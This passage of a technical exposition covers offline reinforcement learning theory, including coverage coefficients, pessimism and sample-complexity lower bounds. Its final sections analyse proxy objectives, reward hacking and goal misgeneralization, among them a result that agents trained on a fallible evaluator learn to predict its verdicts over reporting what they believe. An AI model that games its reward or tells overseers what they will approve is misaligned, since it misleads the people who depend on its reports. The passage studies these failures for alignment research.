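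The argument also works with any other arm in place of a*. Suppose the machine has a third arm that pays with probability 0.95 but is never pulled in the data. The learner will not choose that arm, but the learner will still do nearly as well as A. A pessimistic learner therefore misses improvements that the data cannot confirm.

Jiang and Xie point out that choosing the best worst-case return is different from choosing the smallest worst-case regret. If one arm's mean lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and another's between 0.4 and 1, the first has the better worst-case return. But its regret could be as high as 0.5, while the second arm's is at most 0.2. The short proof above also depends on using returns. In the original example, A's worst-case regret is about 0.25, because B might give a reward every time. So a guarantee for the regret rule still depends on the uncertainty about B.

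### Pessimism over value functions

In a bandit, the learner can count the pulls of each arm. In a sequential problem, the right penalty for a policy depends on C_π, which depends on the occupancy d^π and therefore on transition probabilities the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie present a method that achieves the same result without computing C_π.

For each policy π in a class Π, the learner keeps every function f in its class F whose estimated mean squared Bellman error on the data is below a threshold ε₀. The threshold is of order V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, which is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value function Q^π survives for every policy. The learner then computes the lowest value that any surviving function gives to the policy,

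J⁻(π) = min over surviving f of J_f(π)

and chooses the policy for which J⁻ is highest. Since Q^π is among the survivors, J⁻(π) never exceeds the true return J(π).

In the earlier hospital example, doctors never prescribed a certain drug. If F allows the drug's value to vary independently of everything in the records, the remaining functions include some that give it no value and some that give it a high value. A policy that prescribes the drug then receives the lowest of these values. If F ties the drug's effect to that of other treatments, as a straight line ties the effect of one dose to that of another, fewer functions remain and the penalty is smaller.

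The proof follows the bandit argument. Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π any comparison policy in Π. Then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − J⁻(π̂) ≤ J(π) − J⁻(π)

It remains to bound the gap between the comparison policy's true return and its pessimistic value. The function that gives this lowest value survived the test, so its true mean squared Bellman error on the data is at most 2ε₀. The chain of inequalities in the previous section turns this into

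J(π) − J⁻(π) ≤ √( C_π × 2ε₀ ) / (1 − γ)

The coefficient appears in the analysis, but the learner never has to know it.

We can now compare this with a learner that fits one value function to each policy and trusts the resulting estimates. For that learner, Jiang and Xie's guarantee is

J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) × √( max_π' C_π' × log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

where the maximum runs over every policy in Π. For the pessimistic learner, it is

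J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) × √( C_π × log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

The two bounds differ only in the coefficient, although they rely on different assumptions about the function class. If the worst-covered policy has a coefficient of 10,000 and the comparison policy has one of 4, the pessimistic learner obtains the same bound with 1/2,500 as many records.

| Requirement | Point estimates | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
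| Coverage | every policy in Π | the comparison policy |
| Bellman completeness | every policy in Π | the comparison policy |
| Realizability | every policy in Π | every policy in Π |

Pessimism still needs realizability for every policy because the lower bounds have to be valid. If F lacks the true value function of some bad policy, all the surviving functions may overestimate that policy's value, and the learner may choose it. Completeness matters only for the comparison policy, where it keeps the surviving functions close enough together to make the lower bound tight.

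The pessimistic guarantee holds for all comparison policies at once, so it can be useful even if the data cover the optimal policy poorly. Suppose the optimal policy has a coefficient of 400, which gives a bound of 1.0. Suppose another policy is 0.1 worse than the optimal one but has a coefficient of 4, which gives a bound ten times smaller, 0.1. The learner is then within 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the optimum.

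Searching through every policy, and every value function for each one, is impractical for large classes. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm that alternates between two simpler steps. It finds the surviving function that gives the current policy its lowest value, then raises the probability of the actions that this function rates highly. After K rounds it picks one of the K policies at random, with an added error that shrinks like 1/√K. Coverage of one policy is still enough, but the algorithm needs Bellman completeness for every policy.

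With neural networks, even the first of these steps is hard to do reliably. Practitioners often use a simpler penalty on actions that differ from those in the data. Jiang and Xie warn that this is a poor substitute because it limits only the ratio of action probabilities at each step. The product of those ratios over a trajectory can still grow exponentially with the horizon, as it does in importance sampling.

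### How many records are enough when the data cover the optimal policy?

Rashidinejad and colleagues call the optimal policy's coefficient C*. When the data come from an expert who follows that policy, C* = 1 and copying the expert, known as imitation learning, works well. If the data also contain worse behaviour, C* is larger, and if every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction m of the data, C* is at most 1/m. Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted a single algorithm that works across this range without knowing C*.

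For bandits with N records, choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound gives an expected shortfall of order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms. No method can improve on that rate when C* ≥ 2. When C* is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the expected pulls, so a learner that knows this can ignore the rewards and choose the arm pulled most often. With 100 records and C* = 1.25, the expected shortfall from doing so is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas √(C*/N) is about 0.11. No single setting of the penalty in the lower confidence bound gives the best rate both above and below C* = 2.

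Copying the majority can fail once there is more than one state. With C* = 1.1, the wrong action may be the most frequent one in states that come up almost 10 per cent of the time. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct problems in which a learner that copies the most frequent action loses at least C* − 1, here 0.1, even with unlimited data. The lower confidence bound does much better. For one-step problems with S states, where S is at least 2, its shortfall is of order

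√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N

and the authors prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The term S/N comes from states in which the data happen to contain no example of the best action. With expert data, it is the only term left. For 100 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 when C* = 1 and 0.11 when C* = 2.

For sequential problems, their algorithm needs a number of records of order

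S C* / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ε² )

to come within ε of the optimal return. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a later analysis that reduces the fifth power to a third. They also give a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement falls from 800 million records to 8 million. The improvement comes from a penalty that takes into account how much the value varies between possible next states. Apart from logarithms, neither formula depends on the number of actions.

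The learner can succeed with too little data to estimate the environment's transition probabilities accurately. With 100,000 states and 10 actions, there are 100 billion of these probabilities, but the improved formula requires only about 800 million records for the same accuracy and coverage. Most of the estimates will be poor. This does little harm because pessimism leads the learner to avoid badly estimated actions, and the data cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

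The same guarantee holds for a smaller, clipped coefficient, which caps d^π*(s, a) at 1/S. Suppose the data are uniform over 1,000 states and 10 actions, and the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state, where it always takes the same action. C* is then close to 10,000, but the clipped coefficient is 10.

### How small can the all-policy coefficient be?

A designer who can choose the data might still want to cover every policy. Coverability measures how well the best possible data distribution would do this:

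C_cov = min over D of max over π and (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / D(s, a)

Xie and colleagues define it separately for each time step and take the largest value. At any one step, they show that it equals

Σ over (s, a) of max over π of d^π(s, a)

To prove this, let M(s, a) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches the pair (s, a). If D is proportional to M, no density ratio exceeds the sum of M over all pairs. Conversely, if every ratio is at most C for some D, then M(s, a) ≤ C × D(s, a) for every pair, and summing both sides shows that the sum of M is at most C.

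For Chen and Jiang's branching tree, the formula gives the exact value. The last of H steps has |A|^H state-action pairs, where |A| is the number of actions. For each pair, there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, so the sum is |A|^H. The sum is small when different policies mostly visit the same state-action pairs.

A large state space can still have low coverability if its transitions have a simple structure. In a low-rank environment, the probability of the next state has the form

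P(s' | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)ψ₁(s') + … + φ_d(s, a)ψ_d(s')

for some small number d. For example, a website might have millions of possible pages, but each action might first select one of 20 topics, with probabilities that depend on the current page, and then draw a page from that topic. At any later step, the distribution of states under any policy is a weighted sum of the same d functions ψ.

We can therefore choose d policies such that every policy's state distribution is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −1 and 1. Let D be the average of those d distributions. No policy's probability of visiting a state can exceed the sum of the d policies' probabilities, which is d × D, so the ratio for states is at most d. Taking actions uniformly at random multiplies this bound by |A|, so the coefficient is at most |A|d. With 20 topics and 5 actions, the bound is 100, however many pages the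 site has. Jiang and Xie credit this construction to Chen and Jiang.

Xie and colleagues also show that irrelevant variety does not raise coverability. Suppose a robot has 50 possible positions and 4 actions, and a screen on the wall shows one of a million pictures that the robot cannot influence. For any sequence of pictures, no policy can reach a position with a higher probability than the best policy could without the screen, so averaging over the pictures leaves the sum unchanged, at no more than 200. This bound applies to the best data distribution, which shows the pictures in their natural proportions. A dataset that lacks some of the pictures still has an infinite density ratio.

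Low coverability also helps an agent that collects its own data, even if nobody knows the best distribution. Xie and colleagues study an algorithm that retains only the value functions consistent with its experience and acts on the one that predicts the highest return. If the prediction is wrong, the agent collects data where the error lies. Since different policies visit overlapping regions, the agent cannot keep finding large regions that earlier episodes missed. Under Bellman completeness, the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to C_cov, up to logarithmic factors.

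*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows that low coverability is not enough for sample-efficient learning when the learner has a class of policies but no suitable class of value functions. In some environments with constant coverability, any such learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if it can reset the environment.

A single-policy version of coverability would measure how well the best possible dataset covers the optimal policy alone. Xie and colleagues note that this value is always 1, because the data can come from the optimal policy itself. This is true even of the tree, where the ideal dataset contains only the path to the best leaf, but collecting that dataset requires knowing which leaf is best. Single-policy coverage can describe an existing dataset, but it doesn't measure how hard an environment is to explore.

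### Coverage for one objective or for all of them

C* depends on the objective as well as on the data and the environment. The reward function does not change the occupancy of a fixed policy, but it determines which policy is optimal. Suppose a mouse makes one choice, between cheese on the left and an empty corner on the right, and goes left in 99 per cent of the records. C* is about 1.01 if the objective is to reach the cheese, and 100 if it is to reach the corner.

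All-policy coverage has no such dependence. If no policy has a coefficient above C, the optimal policy for any reward function has a coefficient of at most C too. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the converse also holds. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some objective, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for exactly those actions and 0 for all others. A policy that chooses at random has an occupancy that is a mixture of the occupancies of such policies, so its largest density ratio cannot exceed the largest of theirs. Covering every policy and covering the optimal policy of every objective are therefore the same requirement. (If the guarantee covers only a restricted class of policies, it includes only the objectives whose optimal policies belong to that class.)

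Covering every objective requires a coefficient of at least C_cov, which is exponential for the tree. But if the designer can list m objectives in advance, taking an equal share of the data from each objective's optimal policy gives each of those policies a coefficient of at most m, even in the tree. This bound does not apply to objectives left off the list, whose optimal policies may go where there are no data.

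## Why is good coverage still not enough to learn a good policy?

The guarantees above combine coverage with an assumption about the learner's function class, usually Bellman completeness. This assumption is awkward because enlarging the class can break it. A larger class is more likely to contain the true value function (realizability), but if a function f is added, completeness requires the class to also contain the result of applying the Bellman equation to f. Supervised learning needs only realizability. Chen and Jiang conjectured that offline reinforcement learning needs more, even when the data cover every policy, but they could not prove it.

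They did show what a proof would require. Suppose the learner has a list of m candidate environments that includes the true one. It can compute each candidate's optimal value function and apply every other candidate's Bellman equation to it. The resulting functions automatically satisfy completeness, so the number of records needed grows only in proportion to C log m. A counterexample must therefore have only a few possible value functions but so many possible environments that even log m is huge.

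### Two value functions that the data cannot tell apart

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a family of this kind. The agent's only real decision is at the start. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward at every step. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large pool. From there the agent moves either to state X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to state Y, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the pool states outside the subset, which lead to Y or to another state, Z.

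The environment is one of two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of moving from the subset to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of moving from other pool states to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

With γ = 0.9, the wrong first action costs about 1.0, on a scale where returns can reach 10.

The data sample the pool uniformly. In both types, 1/8 of the pool records lead to X, 1/2 to Y and 3/8 to Z. A learner could identify the type from the reward at Z, but the data contain no records from Z. No policy reaches Z, so the missing records do not affect the coefficient, which is at most 16 for every policy, however large the pool.

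The learner could still try to work out which states belong to the subset, since records of action 2 at the start show some of them. But it also needs records of what happens next from those same states, and in a large pool hardly any state appears twice. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. Since S can be arbitrarily large, coverage and realizability alone cannot give a guarantee that is independent of S.

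The chances and rewards in the table balance, so every pool state has the same value whether or not it belongs to the subset. The function class therefore needs only two functions, one for each type, to represent the value of every policy in every environment. To be complete, the class would also need a separate function for every possible subset, because applying the Bellman equation of a type 2 environment to the type 1 value function gives states in the subset three times the value of the others.

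The difficulty comes from records of pool states that no policy can reach. Without these records, all the pool states in the data would belong to the subset, and we could identify the type from the share that moves to X. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. A density ratio measures only whether the data contain enough of what a policy visits, so we cannot use it to detect over-coverage.

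The argument also works without unreachable states. In a second construction, policies running in the environment generate all the data, and Z is reachable but extremely rare. The number of records must then grow either with the cube root of the number of states, up to logarithmic factors, or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective horizon.

### Complete trajectories do not solve the problem

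The datasets in these constructions consist of separate transitions, and Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would help. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that trajectories don't help in the worst case, at least for estimating the return of a given policy.

Suppose that every function in the class gives two states the same value, and that each state appears at most once in the data. The learner can then do no better than merge the two states, because it has no basis for treating them differently. In the merged model, their transitions are averaged, weighted by how likely each state is to appear in the data. This averaging can misrepresent which states a policy visits. Jia and colleagues define an aggregated concentrability coefficient, which compares the policy's visits in the merged model with the data. They prove that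 the number of records needed can grow in proportion to this coefficient, even when the ordinary coefficient is small.

Their example has three states at each of H steps. The policy to evaluate moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays. The function class does not distinguish states 1 and 2, and state 1 is at least (H − 1)/3 times as common in the data. In a model that merges the two states, the agent therefore leaves the pair with a probability of at most 3/(H + 2) at each step. For H = 30, the merged model gives the agent about a 3 per cent chance of still being in the pair at the last step, although under the policy it actually leaves by the third. At most about one in a billion of the records for the last step come from the pair. The ordinary coefficient is at most of order H³ for every policy, but the aggregated coefficient grows like 2^H.

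With complete trajectories, the learner could solve this example by seeing where two successive steps lead. Jia and colleagues prevent this by copying each step K times. In every copy but the last, the data-collecting policy either stays in the same state or moves to a fresh one drawn from the data distribution for that step, with equal probability. With K = 31, the chance of no fresh draw is less than one in a billion, so what came before a step is almost never informative about what comes after. The policy being evaluated always stays, so its return does not change. The all-policy coefficient rises to order H⁵, and evaluation still takes exponentially many trajectories.

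### The right value function may not be enough to act on

These lower bounds depend on the lack of completeness. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that even with completeness, coverage of the optimal policy is not enough for methods that model only the optimal value function, as many practical methods do. The pessimistic guarantee in the previous section does not apply to these methods because it needs a class that contains the value function of every policy.

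In their construction, the agent first chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group has m states, and the learner doesn't know which states belong to which group. States in group A lead to a state s_A and those in group B to a state s_B, without reward. There the agent makes a final choice between x, y and z. One of x and y is safe and the other is harmful, but which is which varies between environments:

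| | Safe action | Harmful action | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at s_A | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Reward at s_B | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The optimal policy takes the route to group B and then chooses z, for an expected return of 3/2 + Δ. The data contain u and v equally often and always end with z, so the optimal policy's coefficient is 2.

Four functions are enough for realizability, because there are two possibilities for the better of u and v and two for the safer of x and y. All four give every state in both groups a value of 1, the best final reward available from either group. The class is also complete, because applying the Bellman equation to any of the functions gives 1 for the states in the groups and the immediate reward plus 1 for u and v, and the class contains these values.

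A learner facing this class cannot tell whether x or y is the safe action at s_A, because the data never contain either. A random choice between them earns −1/2 on average, so the learner should always choose z there. The route to group A then earns 1/2 in total and the route to group B earns 3/2 + Δ, so choosing the wrong route loses 1 + Δ. The optimal values of u and v differ by only Δ because they are calculated for an agent that chooses the safe action at s_A.

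The learner could identify the better route from the rewards for u and v, but this takes about 1/Δ² records. It could instead look for a state that appears both in a record of u or v and in a record showing where that state leads. As with shared birthdays, such matches become likely only when the number of records approaches the square root of the number of states. Any algorithm therefore needs at least of order

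min( √S, 1/Δ² )

records to do well. For n records from each of the three steps, where m is at least 4n², the proof shows that the average shortfall over the possible environments is at least

½ × (1 − 6n²/m − 4Δ√n)

With 100,000 records from each step, a trillion states in each group and Δ = 0.0001, this is about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for choosing between u and v by coin toss.

As in the earlier example, a learner could tell from complete trajectories which route leads where. Liu and colleagues adapt the technique of fresh random states to prevent this, and obtain a similar bound for trajectories when the horizon is long.

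The guarantee for pessimism still holds, but here its assumptions require a large function class. The class must contain the value function of the policy that always chooses z, which is 0 on the states in group A and 1 on those in group B. To contain this function however the states are divided, the class needs a function for every possible division, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to the number of states.

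### Separating estimation from decision

Liu and colleagues use this example to split the problem in two. The data leave a set of plausible optimal value functions, and the learner has to choose a policy without knowing which of them is right. For any λ > 0, their method satisfies

regret ≤ (decision complexity at λ) + λ × (estimation error)

The estimation error is the largest squared average Bellman error that any plausible function has under the optimal policy's occupancy. Coverage of the optimal policy helps keep this error small.

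The decision complexity is the value of a game. The learner chooses a policy, possibly at random, and an opponent chooses an environment whose optimal value function is in the plausible set. The opponent's score is the learner's regret minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the largest squared average Bellman error of any plausible function under the environment's own optimal policy. It discourages the opponent from choosing implausible environments. In the true environment, these Bellman errors should be small because the data would have eliminated functions with large ones.

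In the construction with u and v, the learner can know the value function almost exactly and still be unable to make a good decision. Suppose that Δ = 0.01 and all four functions remain plausible. Their average Bellman errors under the optimal policy are at most 0.01, so the estimation error is only 0.0001. But no policy has a regret much below 0.5 in every plausible environment. For the penalty to offset this regret, λ must be about 5,000, which makes λ times the estimation error 0.5.

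The decision rule also matters when a good decision is available. Methods that model only optimal values often pick the plausible function that predicts the lowest optimal return, then act as if it were correct. Liu and colleagues give an example with two actions, x and y. One plausible function values them at 1 and 0, and the other at 0.49 and 0.51. The second function predicts the lower optimal return, so the learner chooses y and loses 1 if the first function is right. If it ranked the actions by their worst-case values instead, it would choose x and lose at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' own method solves the game described above, and they acknowledge that solving it is computationally difficult.

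### Conditions that make learning possible

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, avoid Bellman completeness by adding a second function class. They assume density-ratio realizability, which means that this class contains the density ratio of the optimal policy. Their algorithm looks for the optimal occupancy directly. Any occupancy must satisfy a balance condition, that visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from other states. We can write the occupancy as w(s, a) × D(s, a) and attach a multiplier v(s) to the balance condition for each state. This gives

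L(w, v) = (1 − γ) E[ v(s₀) ] + E_D[ w(s, a) × (r + γv(s') − v(s)) ] − α E_D[ h(w(s, a)) ]

where s₀ is the starting state and h is a convex function such as the square. The algorithm maximises L over w and minimises it over v. The expression r + γv(s') − v(s) enters without a square, so the randomness of the next state averages out.

The last term penalises large density ratios, and Zhan and colleagues show why it is needed. Suppose that going left leads to a reward of 1, while going right leads to a choice between two actions, one of which pays 1, but the data don't show which. Both directions have the same optimal value, so without the penalty the algorithm may go right, even with unlimited data. The penalty favours going left because the data do not contain the state on the right. This is essentially the construction with u and v when Δ = 0.

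If the classes contain the solutions w and v of the penalised problem and the data cover the optimal policy, the number of records needed is polynomial. It grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error ε takes 64 times as much data. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' lower bound. In their type 2 environments, the optimal policy's density ratio is zero on every pool state outside the hidden subset, so a class that contains all these ratios needs a function for every subset and is therefore enormous.

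Liu and colleagues identify several other conditions that make good coverage sufficient. The decision complexity is limited if the best action in every state beats all others by at least Δ, and the number of records needed then grows like C/Δ², where C is the optimal policy's coefficient. For continuous actions, value must fall off fast enough as the agent moves away from the best action. A penalty for departing from a reference policy also works, and the number of records needed then grows like 1/ε² if regret includes the penalty.

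Any of these can be combined with any of their conditions for estimation. Bellman completeness, density-ratio realizability and low Bellman rank each suffice. Low Bellman rank means that a function's average Bellman error under a policy is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. It also requires a dataset that has two independent records from each sampled policy and covers the policy vectors. Liu and colleagues prove that learning can become infeasible if either requirement is dropped.

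Their survey of known results shows how the assumptions trade off:

| Class contains | Data cover | Further assumption | Enough to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal value function | every possible transition, even from unreachable states | none | yes |
| every policy's value function | every policy | none | no |
| optimal value function | every policy | Bellman completeness | yes |
| every policy's value function | optimal policy | Bellman completeness | yes |
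| optimal value function | optimal policy | Bellman completeness | no |
| optimal value function | optimal policy | Bellman completeness and linear functions | yes |
| optimal value function | optimal policy | density-ratio realizability, with a value gap or a penalty | yes |

Learning a good policy depends on coverage, the function class, and the rule for choosing a policy. The same dataset, with the same coefficient, can therefore be enough for one learner and useless to another.

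### When the agent can experiment

The lower bounds of Foster, Jia, Liu and their colleagues all depend on dynamics that the learner doesn't know and cannot test. An agent that can experiment in Foster and colleagues' environments only has to try both first actions and compare the average returns, and the number of trials doesn't depend on the number of states. In the basic construction with u and v, a single episode shows where an action leads. We can estimate the return of Jia and colleagues' policy by running it repeatedly. These bounds therefore don't carry over directly to an agent trained by interaction.

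Chen and Jiang's lower bound for branching trees holds even when the learner knows the dynamics completely, because the environments in the proof all have the same deterministic transitions and differ only in the location of the best leaf. The proof also covers learners that choose where to explore.

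## How much harm can a wrong objective do if the data have good coverage?

An agent can learn from experiments how its environment works, but not what its designer wants. Suppose it knows the dynamics and its only error is to pursue a proxy objective R' that nearly agrees with the intended objective R on the data. The harm it can do again depends on density ratios, but the analysis no longer needs Bellman completeness or realizability.

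### A regret bound for proxy objectives

Let ε be the average absolute difference between R and R' under the data distribution D. Let π* be the best policy under R and π' the best policy under R'. If J_R and J_R' are the returns under the two objectives, the regret of π' splits into three parts:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π')
= [J_R(π*) − J_R'(π*)] + [J_R'(π*) − J_R'(π')] + [J_R'(π') − J_R(π')]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy earns more than π' under R'. Each of the other brackets compares one policy's return under two reward functions. A return is the average reward under the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, so the first bracket is the average of R − R' under d^π*, divided by 1 − γ. Moving that average onto the data, as in the guarantee for value functions, multiplies it by at most C_π*. The last bracket works the same way with C_π'. Therefore

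regret of π' ≤ (C_π* + C_π') × ε / (1 − γ)

If the agent's policy falls short of the best return under R' by some amount η, the bound rises by η.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, returns can reach 10. With ε = 0.001, C_π* = 2 and C_π' = 20, the bound is 22 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.22, about 2 per cent of the range of returns. If C_π' is 500 instead, the bound is about 5, half of that range.

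The regret can come very close to this bound. Suppose there is one state, and the agent picks an action at every step. The intended action makes up half of the data and has a reward of 1 under both R and R'. A rare action makes up 0.2 per cent of the data and has a reward of 0.5 under R but 1 under R'. All other actions have a reward of 0 under both. Then ε = 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, and always taking the rare action is optimal for R', tied with always taking the intended action. The rare-action policy has a coefficient of 500 and a return of 5 under R instead of 10. Its regret is 5, and the bound is 5.02.

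This kind of failure can happen even when the data cover the intended policy well. Suppose the intended action makes up 99.9 per cent of the data, and the rest is a harmful action that has reward 0 under R and 1 under R'. C_π* is now 1.001, almost the smallest possible value, and ε is still 0.001. But always taking the harmful action is optimal under R', and its regret is 10, the largest possible. The same is true for any ε above zero if the harmful action's share of the data is ε. A useful bound therefore has to involve the coverage of the policy that is optimal under the proxy.

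C_π' limits how far R' can overvalue the policy it recommends, and C_π* limits how far R' can undervalue the intended policy. *Sail into the Headwind*, a paper on training language models from preference data, similarly distinguishes "Type I" reward hacking, where chance patterns in the dataset make poor choices look good, from "Type II", where they make decent choices look bad.

We can also use the bound in reverse to find which objectives training can exclude. With γ = 0.9, a proxy whose best policy has a regret of at least 1 must differ from R by at least 0.1/(C_π* + C_π') on average over the data. This minimum is 0.0045 when the coefficients add up to 22, and 0.0002 when they add up to 502. If training can exclude every objective that differs from R by more than 0.001, it excludes the proxy in the first case, where coverage is good, but may not in the second.

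A designer who does not know R' cannot calculate C_π', because π' depends on R'. The designer can safely use an all-policy coefficient C instead, which gives a bound of 2Cε/(1 − γ). For the website with 20 topics and 5 actions, the best dataset has a C of at most 100, so the bound is at most 2 when ε = 0.001. For the tree with a million leaves, no dataset gives a useful bound.

### Pessimism over candidate rewards

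Pessimism removes C_π' from the bound. Suppose the learner treats R' as an estimate and keeps every reward function that differs from it by at most ε on average over the data. R is one of them. Let J⁻(π) be the lowest return that any of these functions gives to π, and let the learner choose the policy π̂ with the highest J⁻. The argument for the slot machine then gives

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ J_R(π*) − J⁻(π*) ≤ 2ε × C_π* / (1 − γ)

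The factor of 2 arises because R and the function that gives π* its lowest return can each differ from R' by ε, so they can differ from each other by 2ε. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.04, no matter how badly the data cover π'.

In the example with the rare action, a reward function within ε of R' can lower that action's reward by 0.001/0.002 = 0.5, but the intended action's reward by only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The lowest returns are 5 for the rare action and 9.98 for the intended action, so the learner chooses the intended action.

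This guarantee applies to a learner that keeps many reward functions and hedges between them. It does not cover an agent that has already adopted R' and maximises it, though this is an inference from the two proofs, not a published result. The pessimistic proof needs J⁻(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π*), which holds because the learner chose π̂ to maximise J⁻. The agent's policy maximises J_R' instead, so the inequality is not guaranteed and only the bound with both coefficients remains. This is true even if a cautious learner could have found a better policy in the same data.

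A designer could still use pessimism to choose between several trained agents, by estimating each agent's worst-case return over the plausible reward functions and deploying the one with the highest estimate. The chosen agent would do nearly as well as any well-covered agent in the group. But this doesn't help if all the agents pursue the same proxy. The designer also has to know where each agent would go in deployment. Another option is to train the agent on the worst plausible reward instead of a single estimate. This changes which behaviour earns reward in training, but the agent may still learn another objective that fits the pessimistic rewards only where there are plenty of data.

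An agent trained by interaction also collects its own data. If it already follows π' in training, the data contain what π' visits, and C_π' is close to 1. The proxy may then do little harm until the environment changes. To apply the bound after such a change, we have to compare the policies' occupancies in deployment with the data from training. (The level coefficient, the largest ratio between a level's probability in deployment and in training, measures one kind of change.)

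### Counting only the differences between plausible objectives

The bound allows for any difference between R and R', including one that sits entirely on the worst-covered state and action. Jiang and Xie tighten the guarantee for value functions by considering only the errors that the function class can produce, and the same idea works for rewards. For a set 𝓡 of plausible objectives, define

C_π(𝓡) = max over R₁, R₂ in 𝓡 of |E_{d^π}[R₁ − R₂]| / E_D[ |R₁ − R₂| ]

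This can replace C_π in the regret bound if R and R' both belong to 𝓡. It never exceeds C_π, and it equals C_π if 𝓡 contains every reward function.

In the mouse example, let 𝓡 contain only two objectives, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and treat each maze as a single step with a reward at the end. Suppose the training data come from a mouse that always reaches the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 training maze out of 100. In deployment, the cheese is always away from the corner and every wall layout is new. The new layouts again make the density ratio infinite, but the restricted coefficient is 100 for both the cheese-seeking and the corner-seeking policy, because the two objectives give different rewards in 1 per cent of the training mazes and in all of the new ones. If the cheese had been away from the corner in half of the training mazes, the coefficient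 would be 2.

With a coefficient of 100, the bound on the regret is 200 × 0.01 = 2, which is uninformative because the regret cannot exceed 1. With a coefficient of 2, the two objectives differ by 0.5 on average over the training data, so even a crude training process should be able to reject the corner objective.

Some differences between objectives are harmless however large they are. If R' is R plus 0.1 everywhere, the regret is zero, even though the original bound is 22 when the coefficients add up to 22. More generally, for any function h of the state, we can add h(s) − γh(s') to the reward for moving from s to s'. The later terms cancel along a trajectory, so this adds the same amount, the expected value of h at the start, to every policy's return. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case where h is constant.

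We can avoid penalising these differences by comparing the two policies directly. If the objectives are weighted sums of features, let φ̄* and φ̄' be the average features under π* and π', and let v = φ̄* − φ̄'. Then

regret of π' ≤ √( vᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ v ) × √( E_D[ (R − R')² ] ) / (1 − γ)

The data now need to cover only the direction in which the two policies differ. This holds only if the features can express both objectives.

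### When two objectives agree on all the training data

If R and R' agree exactly on the data, ε is zero, and the regret is also zero as long as both coefficients are finite, however large. If either is infinite, the bound gives no information. With exact agreement, the guarantee therefore depends only on whether the data contain everything that the two policies visit.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a related condition, goal-environment ambiguity, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training as a set of distributions over an environment. Training has this ambiguity between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution.

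Training can be ambiguous between two objectives even when ε > 0. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0 under R but 1 and 0.9 under R'. The same action is best under both, so training is ambiguous between them, but ε is 0.45 if the data contain the actions equally often. Someone who sees the rewards can easily tell the objectives apart, but the behaviour of an optimal agent doesn't show which one it pursues. Conversely, if the objectives disagree only about an action that the data never contain, then ε = 0, but the best policies may differ even in the training environment. An agent that can experiment may discover the difference.

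Friedl and colleagues prove that ambiguity permits goal misgeneralization. They assume that the training process may produce any agent that is optimal under all the training distributions. They also assume that the other objective diverges substantially from the intended one, meaning that under some new distribution, every policy that is optimal for the other objective does very badly under the intended one. The result follows because an agent that is optimal for the other objective everywhere is also optimal for the intended one throughout training, so the training process may produce it. Under the new distribution, this agent remains capable but does very badly under the intended objective.

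Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer is always right during training, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal. The two strategies give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Adding the subtle code to the training data could make the problem worse. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. The added data then resolve the ambiguity in favour of the wrong objective. Wider coverage helps only if the feedback on the new data reflects what the designer wants.

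The definition does not account for near agreement. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 maze out of 100, training is not ambiguous, because an optimal mouse has to reach the cheese in that maze too. But training that stops slightly short of the optimum may still produce a corner-seeking mouse. The regret bound covers such cases through ε. The theorem establishes only that training may produce the misgeneralizing agent, not how likely that is.

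### Correlated proxies

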